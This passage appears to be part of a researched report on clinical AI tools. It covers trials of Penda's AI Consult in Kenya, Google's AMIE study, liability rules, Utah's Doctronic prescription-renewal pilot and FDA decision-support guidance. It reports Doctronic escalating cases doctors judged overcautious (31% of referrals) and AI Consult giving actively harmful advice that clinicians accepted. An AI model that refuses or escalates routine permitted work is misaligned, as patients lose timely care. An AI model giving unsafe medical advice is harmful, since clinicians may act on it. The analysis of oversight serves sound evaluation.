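A panel of 108 physicians rated a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had AI Consult. In the main period, from March 1, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that clinicians with the tool made diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits, compared with 35% for those without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

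Random assignment and blind ratings make this much better evidence than an agreement study. Its main weakness is that the panel saw only the written record. Clinicians with AI Consult wrote longer notes, about 600 characters by the end compared with 490 for those without it. If a clinician told a mother when to bring her child back but didn't write it down, the panel could count the missing follow-up plan against the treatment. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better notes, which are useful but help the patient less than better treatment.

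The physicians also often disagreed about what counted as an error. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between pairs of physicians was 0.22 for treatment. This makes the exact error rates doubtful, but it can't easily explain the difference between the groups, since the physicians didn't know which group they were rating. OpenAI paid for the study, chose the physicians and took part in the analysis, and several of its employees are co-authors.

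Patients reported little difference. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of those treated by clinicians with AI Consult were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of those treated by clinicians without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. About 60% of patients did not answer. Patients may also be poor judges of treatment. Those who had received unsuitable medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only suitable medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the drugs they wanted.

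### Training clinicians to respond

In AI Consult's first month, treatment errors were only 4% less common among clinicians using it than in the other group, and diagnostic errors only 6% less common. Neither difference was statistically significant, even though the clinicians had received some training. About 35% to 40% of visits ended with an unresolved red alert, much the same as when clinicians couldn't see the alerts.

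Penda then appointed experienced colleagues in each clinic to coach the others, discussed real cases in training sessions and told clinicians how their rate of unresolved red alerts compared with their peers'. The rate of unresolved red alerts fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. Clinicians with the tool also seemed to learn from the alerts, because the share of their visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35%.

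Korom and colleagues attribute the improvement to the coaching. The coaching probably helped a great deal, but it can't be credited with all of the improvement, because Penda had also fixed a fault that delayed the alerts and everyone had had a month's practice.

Ranking clinicians by unresolved alerts also carries a risk, because it treats a clinician who rightly rejects bad advice the same as one who ignores good advice. naviHealth's reported target of keeping stays within 1% of the prediction has a similar flaw, although Penda had no money to gain from either answer. Penda could avoid the problem by having a physician review a sample of unresolved alerts and praising clinicians who were right to reject the advice.

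Penda reviewed the deaths of two patients in the study and judged both potentially preventable. One was a young adult with chest pain whose clinician didn't have access to the tool. It was running in the background and produced several red alerts that the clinician couldn't see. The other was an infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen, treated in the study's first month by a clinician who did have access. The tool recommended oxygen, but Penda could not establish whether the clinician saw the alerts, which did not yet appear reliably.

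### The randomized trial of patient outcomes

A second trial began four days after the first study ended. For *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They counted "treatment failures" within 14 days, including return visits for unresolved symptoms, emergency care, wrong prescriptions and deaths. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians judged each case without knowing whether the clinical officer had AI Consult, and a third settled disagreements. The results appeared in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026.

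Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose clinicians had the tool and for 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose clinicians didn't. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, which NPR reported as a "23% decrease". The uncertainty range for this estimate was from 45% lower odds to 8% higher, so the trial did not establish any benefit.

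The raw numbers slightly favour the group without the tool, while the adjusted ones favour the group with it. This can happen when the two groups' patients are spread differently across clinics. For example, the tool might lower failures from 4% to 3% in a clinic with very sick patients and from 1% to 0.8% in a clinic with healthier ones. If clinicians with the tool see 3,000 patients in the first clinic and 1,000 in the second, they have 98 failures. If clinicians without it see 1,000 and 3,000, they have 70, although the tool helped in both clinics. The real groups were also unevenly spread. At one clinic, clinicians with the tool saw 1,088 patients and those without it saw 401, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Adjustment is therefore reasonable, but the result then depends partly on the statistical model.

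The trial was designed to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. Its results make an effect that large unlikely. The best estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

The control group may also have performed better than usual. Some clinicians had used AI Consult for up to 11 weeks in the first study, and any of them assigned to the trial's control group would have brought what they had learned. Penda added no incentives to follow the advice during the trial, so AI Consult's effect may have been weaker than in the months of the first study when clinicians were coached.

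The expert panel did prefer the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool, though it was again judging written records. Clinicians with and without the tool showed no clear difference in how they used antibiotics for fever or treated high blood pressure. Spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient, more than the 4 cents it cost to run the model. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice but had no part in the design or analysis, and two authors hold stock options in Penda.

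### Good advice ignored, bad advice followed

OpenAI says AI Consult keeps clinicians "fully in control". In the trial, the panel reviewed how clinicians responded to 1,000 red alerts. It rated 918 of the alerts safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 42 at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 284 cases.

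Only 82 alerts fell short of the panel's two top ratings, so the advice was sound in at least 634 of the other 716. Clinicians mostly failed to act fully on good advice. They may have had reasons that the record didn't show, such as a patient who couldn't pay for a test, but those are unlikely to account for hundreds of cases.

The opposite mistake, accepting harmful advice, was more visible in the earlier, push-button version. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwanik and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 records from July to September 2024 and found actively harmful advice in 115 visits. Clinicians accepted that advice into the final record in 67 of those visits (58%), although they changed their notes in only 38% of all visits. The tool also fully removed a risk from the clinician's own notes in 118 visits.

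Penda's own check of 100 cases, made soon after it introduced that version, had found no unsafe advice. If 7.8% of the advice was harmful, as the later review found, the chance that 100 cases would contain none is about 1 in 3,000. Penda's reviewers probably used a looser standard, or the software had changed. A hospital that relies only on its own audit before buying such a tool could easily misjudge its safety.

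Unlike some experiments on automation bias, these reviews did not use planted errors, so they can't show what each clinician would have done without the advice. But they suggest that leaving the final decision to the clinician is a weak safeguard when the clinician has ten minutes and a waiting room full of patients. Njeri told NPR that her team may see five or six patients an hour.

### AMIE: a physician watching every conversation

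*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested a much more cautious arrangement in Boston. Up to five days before their urgent appointments at a primary care clinic, 100 adults chatted with AMIE, a Google system that asks about symptoms and suggests possible diagnoses.

One of seven supervising physicians watched each chat live through a shared screen. The supervisor had to stop the chat if they saw an immediate danger to someone, serious distress caused by the AI or potential for clinical harm, or if the patient asked to stop. No chat was stopped. Supervisors spoke to patients on three occasions, once to rule out an emergency, once to explain when to seek emergency care and once because AMIE had described a past operation as upcoming. The supervisor could correct mistakes after each chat.

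This record is encouraging, but 100 conversations are too few to rule out rare dangers. If one conversation in 50 needed stopping, a sample of 100 would still include none about 13% of the time. The clinic had also screened out emergencies, pregnant patients and mental health problems. Two of the three remarks were about emergencies, so an unsupervised system would have left those questions to the patient.

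The patient's doctor, nurse practitioner or trainee physician received AMIE's conversation with the patient, a summary and a list of possible diagnoses, then saw the patient and made all treatment decisions. AMIE also wrote treatment plans, which the researchers kept from both patients and doctors. Physicians later compared the plans without knowing who had written them, and found AMIE's about as safe and appropriate as the doctors' but less practical and less cost-effective. AMIE's list included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases, and its first choice was right in 56%.

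In 16 of the 60 surveys clinicians completed after the visits, they said they had not had a chance to read AMIE's material. That did no harm here, because they examined the patient anyway. But a clinic could not have relied on doctors to catch AMIE's mistakes before the visit. Live supervision is safer and makes sense for a first test, but it takes one physician's time for each conversation on top of the appointment, and a clinic short of doctors could hardly keep that up.

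### Duties on hospitals and clinicians

Kenya's medical device regulator decided that AI Consult was outside its remit. The US Food and Drug Administration's test for such software depends partly on whether the clinician can check the reasons for its advice. Other US rules apply to the hospital or clinician who uses the software.

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 federal rule applied this ban to "patient care decision support tools", which include paper flowcharts as well as AI. The rule gave hospitals and other providers until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify which of their tools use race, sex, age, disability or a similar trait as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. One such tool is a formula that adjusts a kidney test result for race.

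The duty to search for such tools doesn't cover software that discriminates without using any of these traits. The algorithms that used past spending to estimate medical need disadvantaged Black patients without using race as an input. The general ban still applies to a hospital that uses such an algorithm, but the hospital might not find the problem by checking the inputs. It would have to compare the results for different groups of patients.

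A 2025 version of California's SB 503, a bill on bias in clinical AI, went further by covering foreseeable bias in the software's outputs and placing duties on developers as well as on the hospitals and clinics that use their products. Developers are better placed to test for bias, since a small clinic seldom has enough patients to detect a difference between groups.

State laws on review and disclosure vary with what the software does. Under Texas's SB 1188, in force since September 2025, a practitioner who uses AI to recommend a diagnosis or treatment must review the records it creates and tell patients about its use. California's AB 3030 requires messages to patients about their health that are written by generative AI to disclose that fact and explain how to reach a person, unless a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. Illinois forbids therapists to use AI-generated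 treatment plans they haven't reviewed and approved.

If Penda's clinics were in Texas, they would have to tell patients about AI Consult. California's AB 3030 would not require this, because AI Consult sends its advice only to the clinician. AMIE talks to patients directly, so AB 3030 would probably require a notice on its messages. Like the laws on insurance denials, none of these three laws sets a minimum time for a review. Disclosure is of limited use to a sick patient, who can rarely judge the software or find a clinic that doesn't use it. It matters more afterwards, because a patient who knows software was involved can ask what it recommended.

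### Who is liable for wrong advice

Under American malpractice law, clinicians are generally liable if they fail to act as a reasonably competent colleague would have in the same situation and that failure injures the patient. Using software doesn't change this test. The table shows how it applies to the four possible combinations.

| Software's advice | Clinician follows it | Clinician rejects it |
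|---|---|---|
| Correct | Good care; little basis for a claim | May be liable if a competent colleague would have acted on it |
| Wrong | May be liable if a competent colleague would have noticed | Good care; little basis for a claim |

If a doctor had given bevacizumab to a bleeding patient because Watson recommended it, the recommendation would have been a poor defence, because the danger was well known and any oncologist could have checked it. A clinician has a better defence when the mistake is hard to see, for example when the software misreads a scan in a way that most specialists would miss.

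Rejecting correct advice may become the greater legal risk. Before AI Consult, a family suing over a missed diagnosis had to show what the clinician should have noticed. Now the record may include a red alert about the problem and show when the clinician dismissed it. An alert doesn't set the standard of care by itself, and a clinician who had a good reason to reject it can explain that reason. But a reason written down during the visit will be much more convincing than one offered two years later. Asking for a short reason with every rejected red alert would therefore protect careful clinicians, though it would require some extra typing.

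Fear of being sued could also push clinicians to accept advice they doubt, since few want to explain why they overruled a warning. Routinely accepting the advice would be good if it were nearly always right, but with about 4% of red alerts at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, it would also add some harmful treatments to patients' records.

A hospital usually shares liability for the negligence of clinicians it employs. It may also be liable for its own conduct, such as buying a tool without testing it on patients like its own or continuing to use it after repeated complaints. In a case against Penda, a lawyer would probably ask why the alerts did not appear reliably in the first month.

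Software companies are harder to sue. Makers of drugs and devices can often meet their duty to warn by warning the doctor, who is supposed to pass the warning on or act on it. Software companies can make a similar argument because a clinician makes the final decision. American courts also haven't settled when software counts as a product under product liability law. The EU has settled this with a directive that expressly includes software and applies to products put on the market after December 9, 2026. In the United States, hospitals can ask for a contract that makes the developer pay for harm caused by its errors, but a small clinic has little power to insist on one.

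## Utah's AI prescription renewals and the federal test for treatment software

Watson and AI Consult leave the treatment decision to a clinician. In Utah, a New York company called Doctronic is testing software that is eventually supposed to renew most prescriptions without a clinician. The state set aside some of its licensing rules for the pilot, which opened to patients around the start of 2026. Doctors still approve every renewal, but they are supposed to check fewer as the pilot goes on.

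### One renewal, step by step

Suppose a woman in rural Utah has taken lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug, for years and has run out of refills. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the steps she would follow. Despite the word "draft" in the title, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025.

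A patient opens an account on Doctronic's website and verifies their identity through an outside service. They must also show that they are physically in Utah, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*. They then photograph their pill bottles or an old label, and the software reads the drug, the dose and the patient's name. If the name doesn't match their identity, the software tells them it can't help.

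Next, Doctronic looks up her prescriptions through Surescripts, a national pharmacy database. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over the case. Otherwise the chatbot confirms the drug and dose and asks why she takes it and how well it works. It also asks about side effects, other drugs and supplements, allergies, symptoms, and recent changes in her health. It checks with her whether she has had the laboratory tests she was due.

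The software compares the patient's answers with clinical guidelines and either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug or change a dose, and the patient can ask for a doctor at any point. The pharmacy receives the renewal marked as coming from an AI system, and a pharmacist who has doubts can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

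Doctronic charges $4 for a renewal, which gives it an incentive to approve too many. The companies in Medicare's WISeR pilot have the opposite incentive because they earn money only by refusing requests. Doctronic's fee is too small to put much pressure on any one decision, but it is also too small to pay for much human review, since $4 would cover only 72 seconds of a physician's time at an assumed rate of $200 an hour.

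### The drugs on the list

The agreement lists 192 drugs, which most reports round to 190. Many are long-term treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, depression and asthma. The list excludes injectables and controlled substances, including opioids and the usual stimulants for ADHD. It includes ibuprofen and naproxen, so news reports that the pilot excludes pain drugs can only be true of stronger ones.

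In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy reviewed the pilot in its *Policy Memorandum*. The memo describes the list as also excluding drugs that require routine laboratory monitoring. That is hard to reconcile with the list itself, which includes metformin for diabetes and levothyroxine for an underactive thyroid. The memo names kidney tests as relevant to metformin and includes thyroid tests among the useful information in a full health record. Doctronic can ask patients whether they had a blood test, but the pharmacy data doesn't include the result.

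The pharmacy record shows which drugs a patient has collected. A full health record could also show that the patient's kidneys are failing, that their blood pressure has dropped too low, or that a hospital doctor stopped the drug last week although the prescription still looks active. The office conceded that such information is most useful in managing long-term illness, which is what the pilot does. Drug Topics (2026), a magazine for pharmacists, quoted a related objection that Doctronic can't measure the blood pressure of someone renewing lisinopril, but a pharmacist can.

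The office considered requiring patients to share their health record or accept a free video appointment before renewal. It decided against this because it would shut out people who have no regular doctor or who decline the appointment. By one estimate, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. The office instead recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their record or accept the appointment, and write down their reasons if they refuse both.

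The memo also proposed tighter rules for the riskiest drugs. It recommended removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, from the list. Before renewing the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, Doctronic should ask about unusual bruising, blood in the urine, planned operations and similar warning signs, and send the patient to a physician if any answer is yes. These patients should also see a physician after about 90 days, and a physician should review their cases twice a year after that. The memo does not mention ticagrelor, another antiplatelet drug on the original list.

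Utah has since removed the heart rhythm drug. AP reported in July that "several" drugs had been removed, while HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) reported two.

### How the doctors' checks are supposed to shrink

The agreement divides the pilot into three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What doctors check | Level of human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
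| One | First 250 | Every renewal, before it reaches the pharmacy | Sign-off or full review |
| Two | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after the software has issued it | After-the-fact review |
| Three | Everyone later | Escalated cases, and 5% to 10% of renewals each month | Exception review, with after-the-fact sampling |

Press accounts at the launch described a different plan, in which doctors would check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug and the software would then handle that class on its own. The agreement counts 250 patients in total and adds the second phase. The drug list has nine classes, so the plan in the press accounts would have required 2,250 checks.

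State officials promised in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that Doctronic would have to show consistent safety, not merely reach its 250th patient, before moving to phase two. But the agreement sets no figure for how often doctors must agree with the software, which leaves the decision to officials' judgement.

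In July, Doctronic expected to move to fully automated renewals soon. In October, doctors still had to approve every renewal, according to *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Origo. The agreement's 12-month term ended later that month, and the company could ask for one extension of up to a year.

### The first results

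TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the state's figures for the pilot's first five months. The software recommended renewal in 72% of cases. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The software referred the remaining 28% of cases to doctors, who thought 31% of these referrals were overcautious.

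Of every 1,000 requests, the software would recommend renewing 720. Doctors would agree with about 655 of those recommendations and want more information about the other 65. The software would escalate the remaining 280 requests, about 87 of which would not need a doctor.

The 65 renewals are the main concern as human review shrinks. In phase one, the doctor can ask for the laboratory result before the patient gets the drug. In phase two, the software would already have sent the prescription by the time a doctor could ask for the result. In phase three, doctors sampling 5% to 10% of renewals would see three to seven of the 65, and nobody would review the rest.

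Most of the disagreements between Doctronic and doctors may be harmless, since a doctor who asks for a kidney test will often find that the kidneys are fine. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had rated the disagreements on a published risk scale and put none above "minor-to-moderate". Outside testers who tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, but the office judged that these posed little danger to ordinary users and that the software could not dispense controlled substances.

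The agreement rate doesn't account for missing information, because the doctors judged each renewal on what the software had gathered. If the chatbot failed to ask about a recent hospital stay, or the patient forgot to mention it, the doctor would probably agree with a renewal that a full record would have ruled out. The state could measure how often this happens by obtaining the health records of a random sample of patients and asking a second doctor to decide from those.

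Zach Boyd, who heads the AI office, told AP that Doctronic had been too cautious so far. His office says it is in no hurry to change that. This seems wise, because software that escalates fewer easy cases will probably also escalate fewer difficult ones, unless it gets better at telling them apart.

### The evidence offered at launch

Utah approved the pilot before anyone had published results on renewals. Doctronic's application relied on a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth cases, in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's scientists, including its two founders, wrote the study, and nobody had independently reviewed it.

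A program that does well in urgent care could still be poor at renewing prescriptions. In urgent care, the software has to work out what is causing a new problem, such as a sore throat. A patient renewing lisinopril already has a diagnosis, so the software has to detect what has changed since a doctor last prescribed the drug, such as a pregnancy or a new medicine that reacts badly with it.

The 99.2% agreement on treatment is also less impressive beside another result from the same study. The software's leading diagnosis differed from the clinician's in 19% of the 500 cases, or 95, but their treatment plans differed in only 4. The study therefore counted the treatments as matching in at least 91 cases where the leading diagnoses differed. That can be reasonable, because a doctor may recommend rest and fluids for several different infections, but it suggests that many of the cases were easy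 to match or that the standard for a match was loose.

Experts who reviewed the cases with different diagnoses judged Doctronic's performance superior in 36.1% of them, or about 34 cases, so the clinician isn't always right. As with Watson, though, agreement with doctors doesn't show that patients did well. The study also could not show how often the software would renew a drug that a patient should have stopped taking.

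Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah should have demanded data on renewals before the launch. Doctronic could have run its software in the background on requests that doctors were already handling, as Penda did with half its clinicians in Nairobi. Phase one collects similar evidence because a doctor approves each renewal, but patients already rely on the chatbot's questions.

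### What 250 checks can show

Suppose doctors check the first 250 renewals and find no serious error. The software could still make serious errors at a rate of about 1.2%. If the true rate is *p*, and each renewal is equally and independently likely to go wrong, the chance of seeing no errors in 250 renewals is

*(1 − p)²⁵⁰*

This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.2%, and a clean record would be surprising at any higher rate. Statisticians estimate the highest plausible error rate with a shortcut called the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of error-free cases. The table shows this upper limit for different numbers of checks. The first row uses the exact formula because the shortcut doesn't work for such a small number.

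| Renewals checked, no serious error found | Highest plausible error rate | Serious errors per 10,000 renewals at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | 4,500 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 (phases one and two) | 0.24% | 24 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |

The true rate may be far below these limits, or even zero, but 250 checks are too few to distinguish a system that makes one serious error in 100 renewals from one that makes almost none.

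The 1.2% limit is also an average across drugs with very different risks, including vitamin D and the blood thinner apixaban. If only 5 of the 250 patients took a blood thinner and all 5 renewals were sound, the error rate for blood thinners could still be as high as 45%. Checking 250 renewals in each class, as the early reports described, would give every class its own limit of 1.2%. It would also delay phase two for rarely used drugs, but that delay seems justified for the dangerous ones.

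The calculation assumes that the doctors recognise every serious error they see. Some errors become visible only later, for instance when a patient on a blood thinner bleeds two months after the renewal. Doctronic must report any harm it learns of, but a patient who goes to hospital may never tell the company. The calculation also applies only to the version of the software that the doctors checked. Michelle Mello, a Stanford health law scholar, has warned of "scope creep", in which a company changes a product after approval and the changes receive much less scrutiny than the original product did.

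The monthly sample in phase three protects individual patients even less. Suppose Doctronic issued 10,000 renewals in a month, 10 of them seriously wrong. A 5% sample would miss all 10 errors about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample about 35% of the time. If the fault persisted for a year, either sample would almost certainly find it, but the check would not help most of the affected patients.

### The case for renewing without an appointment

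Utah's main argument is that running out of medicine harms people. The AI office cites estimates that link failing to take medication as prescribed to about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States and $100 billion to $300 billion in avoidable spending. Quick renewals would help only some of the people behind those figures, which cover everyone who misses doses, including those who forget, can't afford their drugs or dislike the side effects.

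New patients in Utah may wait weeks or months for an appointment, and all but five of the state's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A chatbot that answers renewal requests within minutes, at night and in several languages would be valuable to someone with two days of pills left. Pharmacists in Utah can already give an emergency refill of many drugs without the doctor's approval, but only for 30 days or the quantity last dispensed.

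The office's strongest point is that doctors often renew prescriptions after only a cursory review. In many clinics, a doctor covering for a colleague works through a queue of refill requests with little time to check recent test results. Doctronic's long list of questions could well be more thorough. If so, comparing the software with a careful physician who knows the patient sets the standard too high.

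But the office admitted that there is little national data on how closely doctors look at each renewal. Its comparison is therefore unproven, and there is even less support for the claim Doctronic's co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, made to Politico that the system was "infinitely safer than a human doctor". A fair test would send the same requests, including some that there is good reason to refuse, to Doctronic and to ordinary clinics.

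Utah doesn't yet claim to have shown that the service benefits patients. Its AI office wrote on its status page that it lacked robust evidence because it had scheduled most measurements of benefit for later phases. Putting safety first is sensible, but it means Utah may have to decide whether to reduce human review before it knows how much patients gain.

### The doctors' objections

On April 20, 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state in a letter to suspend the pilot immediately. (AP dates the letter to March.) They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. They argued that each refill is a chance to adjust the dose and to check for side effects, new drug interactions and whether the medicine still works. A patient who keeps refilling without that check may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

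The board's chair, Alan Smith, gave AP the example of blood thinners, which become dangerous if a patient develops a stomach ulcer. He said that when he sees people after six months, their medical situation has often changed.

The state refused to suspend the pilot. It replied a day later that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the board's role was only advisory. It also complained that the board members should have acted through a public meeting. Physician review means the software is not yet prescribing alone, but it does little to address the board's underlying worry, since the purpose of the pilot is to find out whether doctors can stop reviewing every renewal.

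The American Medical Association (AMA) objects to AI prescribing without a physician's input, and warned that "prescription renewals aren't routine checkboxes". The American College of Physicians, which represents specialists in internal medicine, objected more specifically to any system that approves renewals without a physician reviewing them at the time. It noted that a refill request may be when someone discovers that a condition is getting worse.

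In Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm*, Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, described a patient who comes in for a renewal and mentions a headache or a rash, leaving the clinician to decide whether the drug is causing it. Doctronic asks about new symptoms, so patients may well report the headache. But nobody has published evidence on how well it evaluates such answers, or on whether patients tell a chatbot the things they would mention in passing to a doctor.

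Adam Meier of the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes medical AI, told AP that opposition comes mainly from doctors' fears for their income. Doctors do have income at stake, but that doesn't make Smith wrong about blood thinners, and the state accepted part of the clinical criticism when it removed flecainide from the list.

### What Utah waived

Utah created its AI office in 2024 and authorized it to offer companies a "regulatory mitigation agreement", which the Utah Legislature's *Utah Code* defines as permission to use AI despite a law that might impede it. The agency that regulates the industry must also agree, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. For Doctronic, that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing, which the medical board advises.

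The division promised not to enforce the rule against practising without a licence when Doctronic's software renews a prescription under the agreement. It also waived some duties of telehealth providers, including the duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic must still log every step of the software's decisions for reviewers. The office can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

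Under another clause, the division will not discipline a Doctronic doctor who relies on the software and whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber. In phase three, the state would therefore allow a prescription to carry the name of a physician who has never seen the patient's file. That is less involvement than in Cigna's batch signatures, which required a doctor to click. The label telling the pharmacist that the renewal came from AI is more accurate than the doctor's name, and it would be better if it also showed whether a doctor had checked that particular prescription.

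AP reported that a board of five AI specialists, none of them doctors, oversees the pilot. The board is well qualified to judge whether the software is secure or whether a new version needs fresh tests, but without a doctor it is poorly qualified to decide whether a disagreement over a patient's kidney function was "minor". The state can consult outside doctors, and it invited the medical board to review the data, but a doctor with a vote on the oversight board would have more influence.

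Under the agreement, a patient injured by a renewal keeps her usual right to sue. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance, which the company says holds the software to the same standard as a physician. But the insurance pays only if Doctronic is liable, and Doctronic's terms of service stated that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, so at $4 a renewal the cap would nearly always be $200.

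The AI office found these terms in its May review, about four months after patients started using the service. It proposed that Doctronic delete the malpractice clause and not apply the cap to renewals. Mello still criticised the contract in *JAMA Health Forum* for leaving Doctronic's accountability for injuries unclear. The state should have settled this before the first renewal, because in phase three many patients would have no individual doctor whose decision they could challenge.

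### Other pilots

Utah has since approved several similar pilots, with stricter conditions for at least two of them. Legion Health's software must send a patient to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy, according to a Utah Department of Commerce summary of the agreement. Nolla Health's app goes beyond renewals. Since October 5, 2026, it has used facial photographs and a medical history to select acne creams and gels for adults in Utah who have never had a prescription for them.

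| Company | What the software does | Doctors check before issue | Doctors check afterwards | Agreement required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | Renews about 190 drugs | First 250 patients | Next 1,000 patients, then 5% to 10% a month | No figure |
| Legion Health | Renews prescriptions | First 250 requests | Next 1,000 requests, then a monthly sample | Over 98%, then over 99% |
| Nolla Health | Prescribes eight acne medicines | First 100 patients | Next 400 patients, then at least 10% a month | At least 95% |

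Legion can have no more than four disagreements in its first 250 requests. At the rate in Doctronic's early results, doctors would question about 22 of every 250 renewals it recommended. Doctronic would fail both Legion's test and Nolla's if the state measured agreement the same way for all three. With a numerical standard, a company knows in advance what it has to achieve, and officials have a harder time approving a disappointing result.

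Nolla must also catch every patient whom its rules bar from a drug, according to the law firm Holland & Knight's summary, *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). This requirement addresses a weakness of agreement rates, which count trivial and dangerous disagreements equally. But even if Nolla missed no warnings in 100 patients, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 3%. That risk is easier to accept for acne creams, whose side effects are mostly redness and peeling, than for blood thinners.

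Nolla met with the medical board before the state approved it, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. The state also approved August AI, which would renew long-term prescriptions much as Doctronic does, and Expect Fitness, which would plan exercises for women with pelvic floor problems.

Elsewhere, Texas and Wyoming are waiving rules for AI companies, and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have proposed licensing AI medical services. Bressman also favours licensing, but only if AI must pass rigorous tests comparable to a doctor's training. This would require evidence before launch, whereas Utah has been collecting it afterwards.

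### When treatment software is a medical device

States decide who may practise medicine, but the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, and software can be one. A 2016 law exempts some clinical decision support. To qualify, software must meet four conditions, three of which Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) sets out in detail:

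- it does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic tests and monitors;
- it displays, analyses or prints medical information;
- it supports a health professional, or makes recommendations to one, about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
- it enables that professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

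The fourth condition, that doctors can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, matters most. If a program recommends a lower dose of a drug and shows the doctor the patient's kidney result and the guideline it used, she can check the reasoning and disagree. If it shows only "reduce dose", she must either trust it or work out the dose herself. According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers disclose, among other things, the patients the software is meant for, the data it needs and, in plain language, how they developed and tested the algorithm.

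This condition concerns whether a doctor can review the basis for the software's recommendation. Like several of the state insurance laws, the federal test doesn't ensure that the review takes place. A doctor who approves a recommendation after ten seconds hasn't reviewed its basis, but the software may still qualify for the exemption if she could have.

### What the January 2026 guidance changed

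The FDA published new guidance on these conditions on January 6, 2026, the day Politico reported the start of Utah's pilot. The law has not changed, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), but the agency now reads it more loosely. The new guidance is more explicit than the 2022 version in permitting software to offer a single recommendation, according to *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* by the consultancy Hardian Health.

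A single recommendation is quicker to use than a list of options, and sometimes only one treatment makes sense. But it is also easier to accept without thinking, so the doctor's ability to check the reasons becomes more important.

The FDA also removed most of the wording under which software for urgent decisions automatically failed the third condition. The National Law Review reports that the agency will now consider how urgent a decision is, and how far the software automates it, when judging whether a professional can really review the advice. Both factors fit better there, because a doctor with 20 seconds to act can't check much, however clear the software's explanation is.

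The FDA made these changes without inviting public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) calls this unusual for revisions of this size. The agency's commissioner said the changes would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" in AI, although the guidance does not specifically mention AI.

### Why software without a clinician fits badly

AI Consult would fit the exemption quite well if Penda used it in the United States, because it gives a clinician a recommendation and a reason. Doctronic's case is weaker and gets worse with each phase. In phase one, a physician receives the software's recommendation with the patient's answers and can reject it. The company could argue that this is decision support, even though the patient, rather than the physician, talks to the chatbot.

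In phase two, the software issues an order by sending the prescription before any physician sees it, so the later review can't influence the decision to renew. In phase three, no physician sees most renewals. The third and fourth conditions both depend on a professional who receives advice and decides what to do with it, and most patients would have no such professional.

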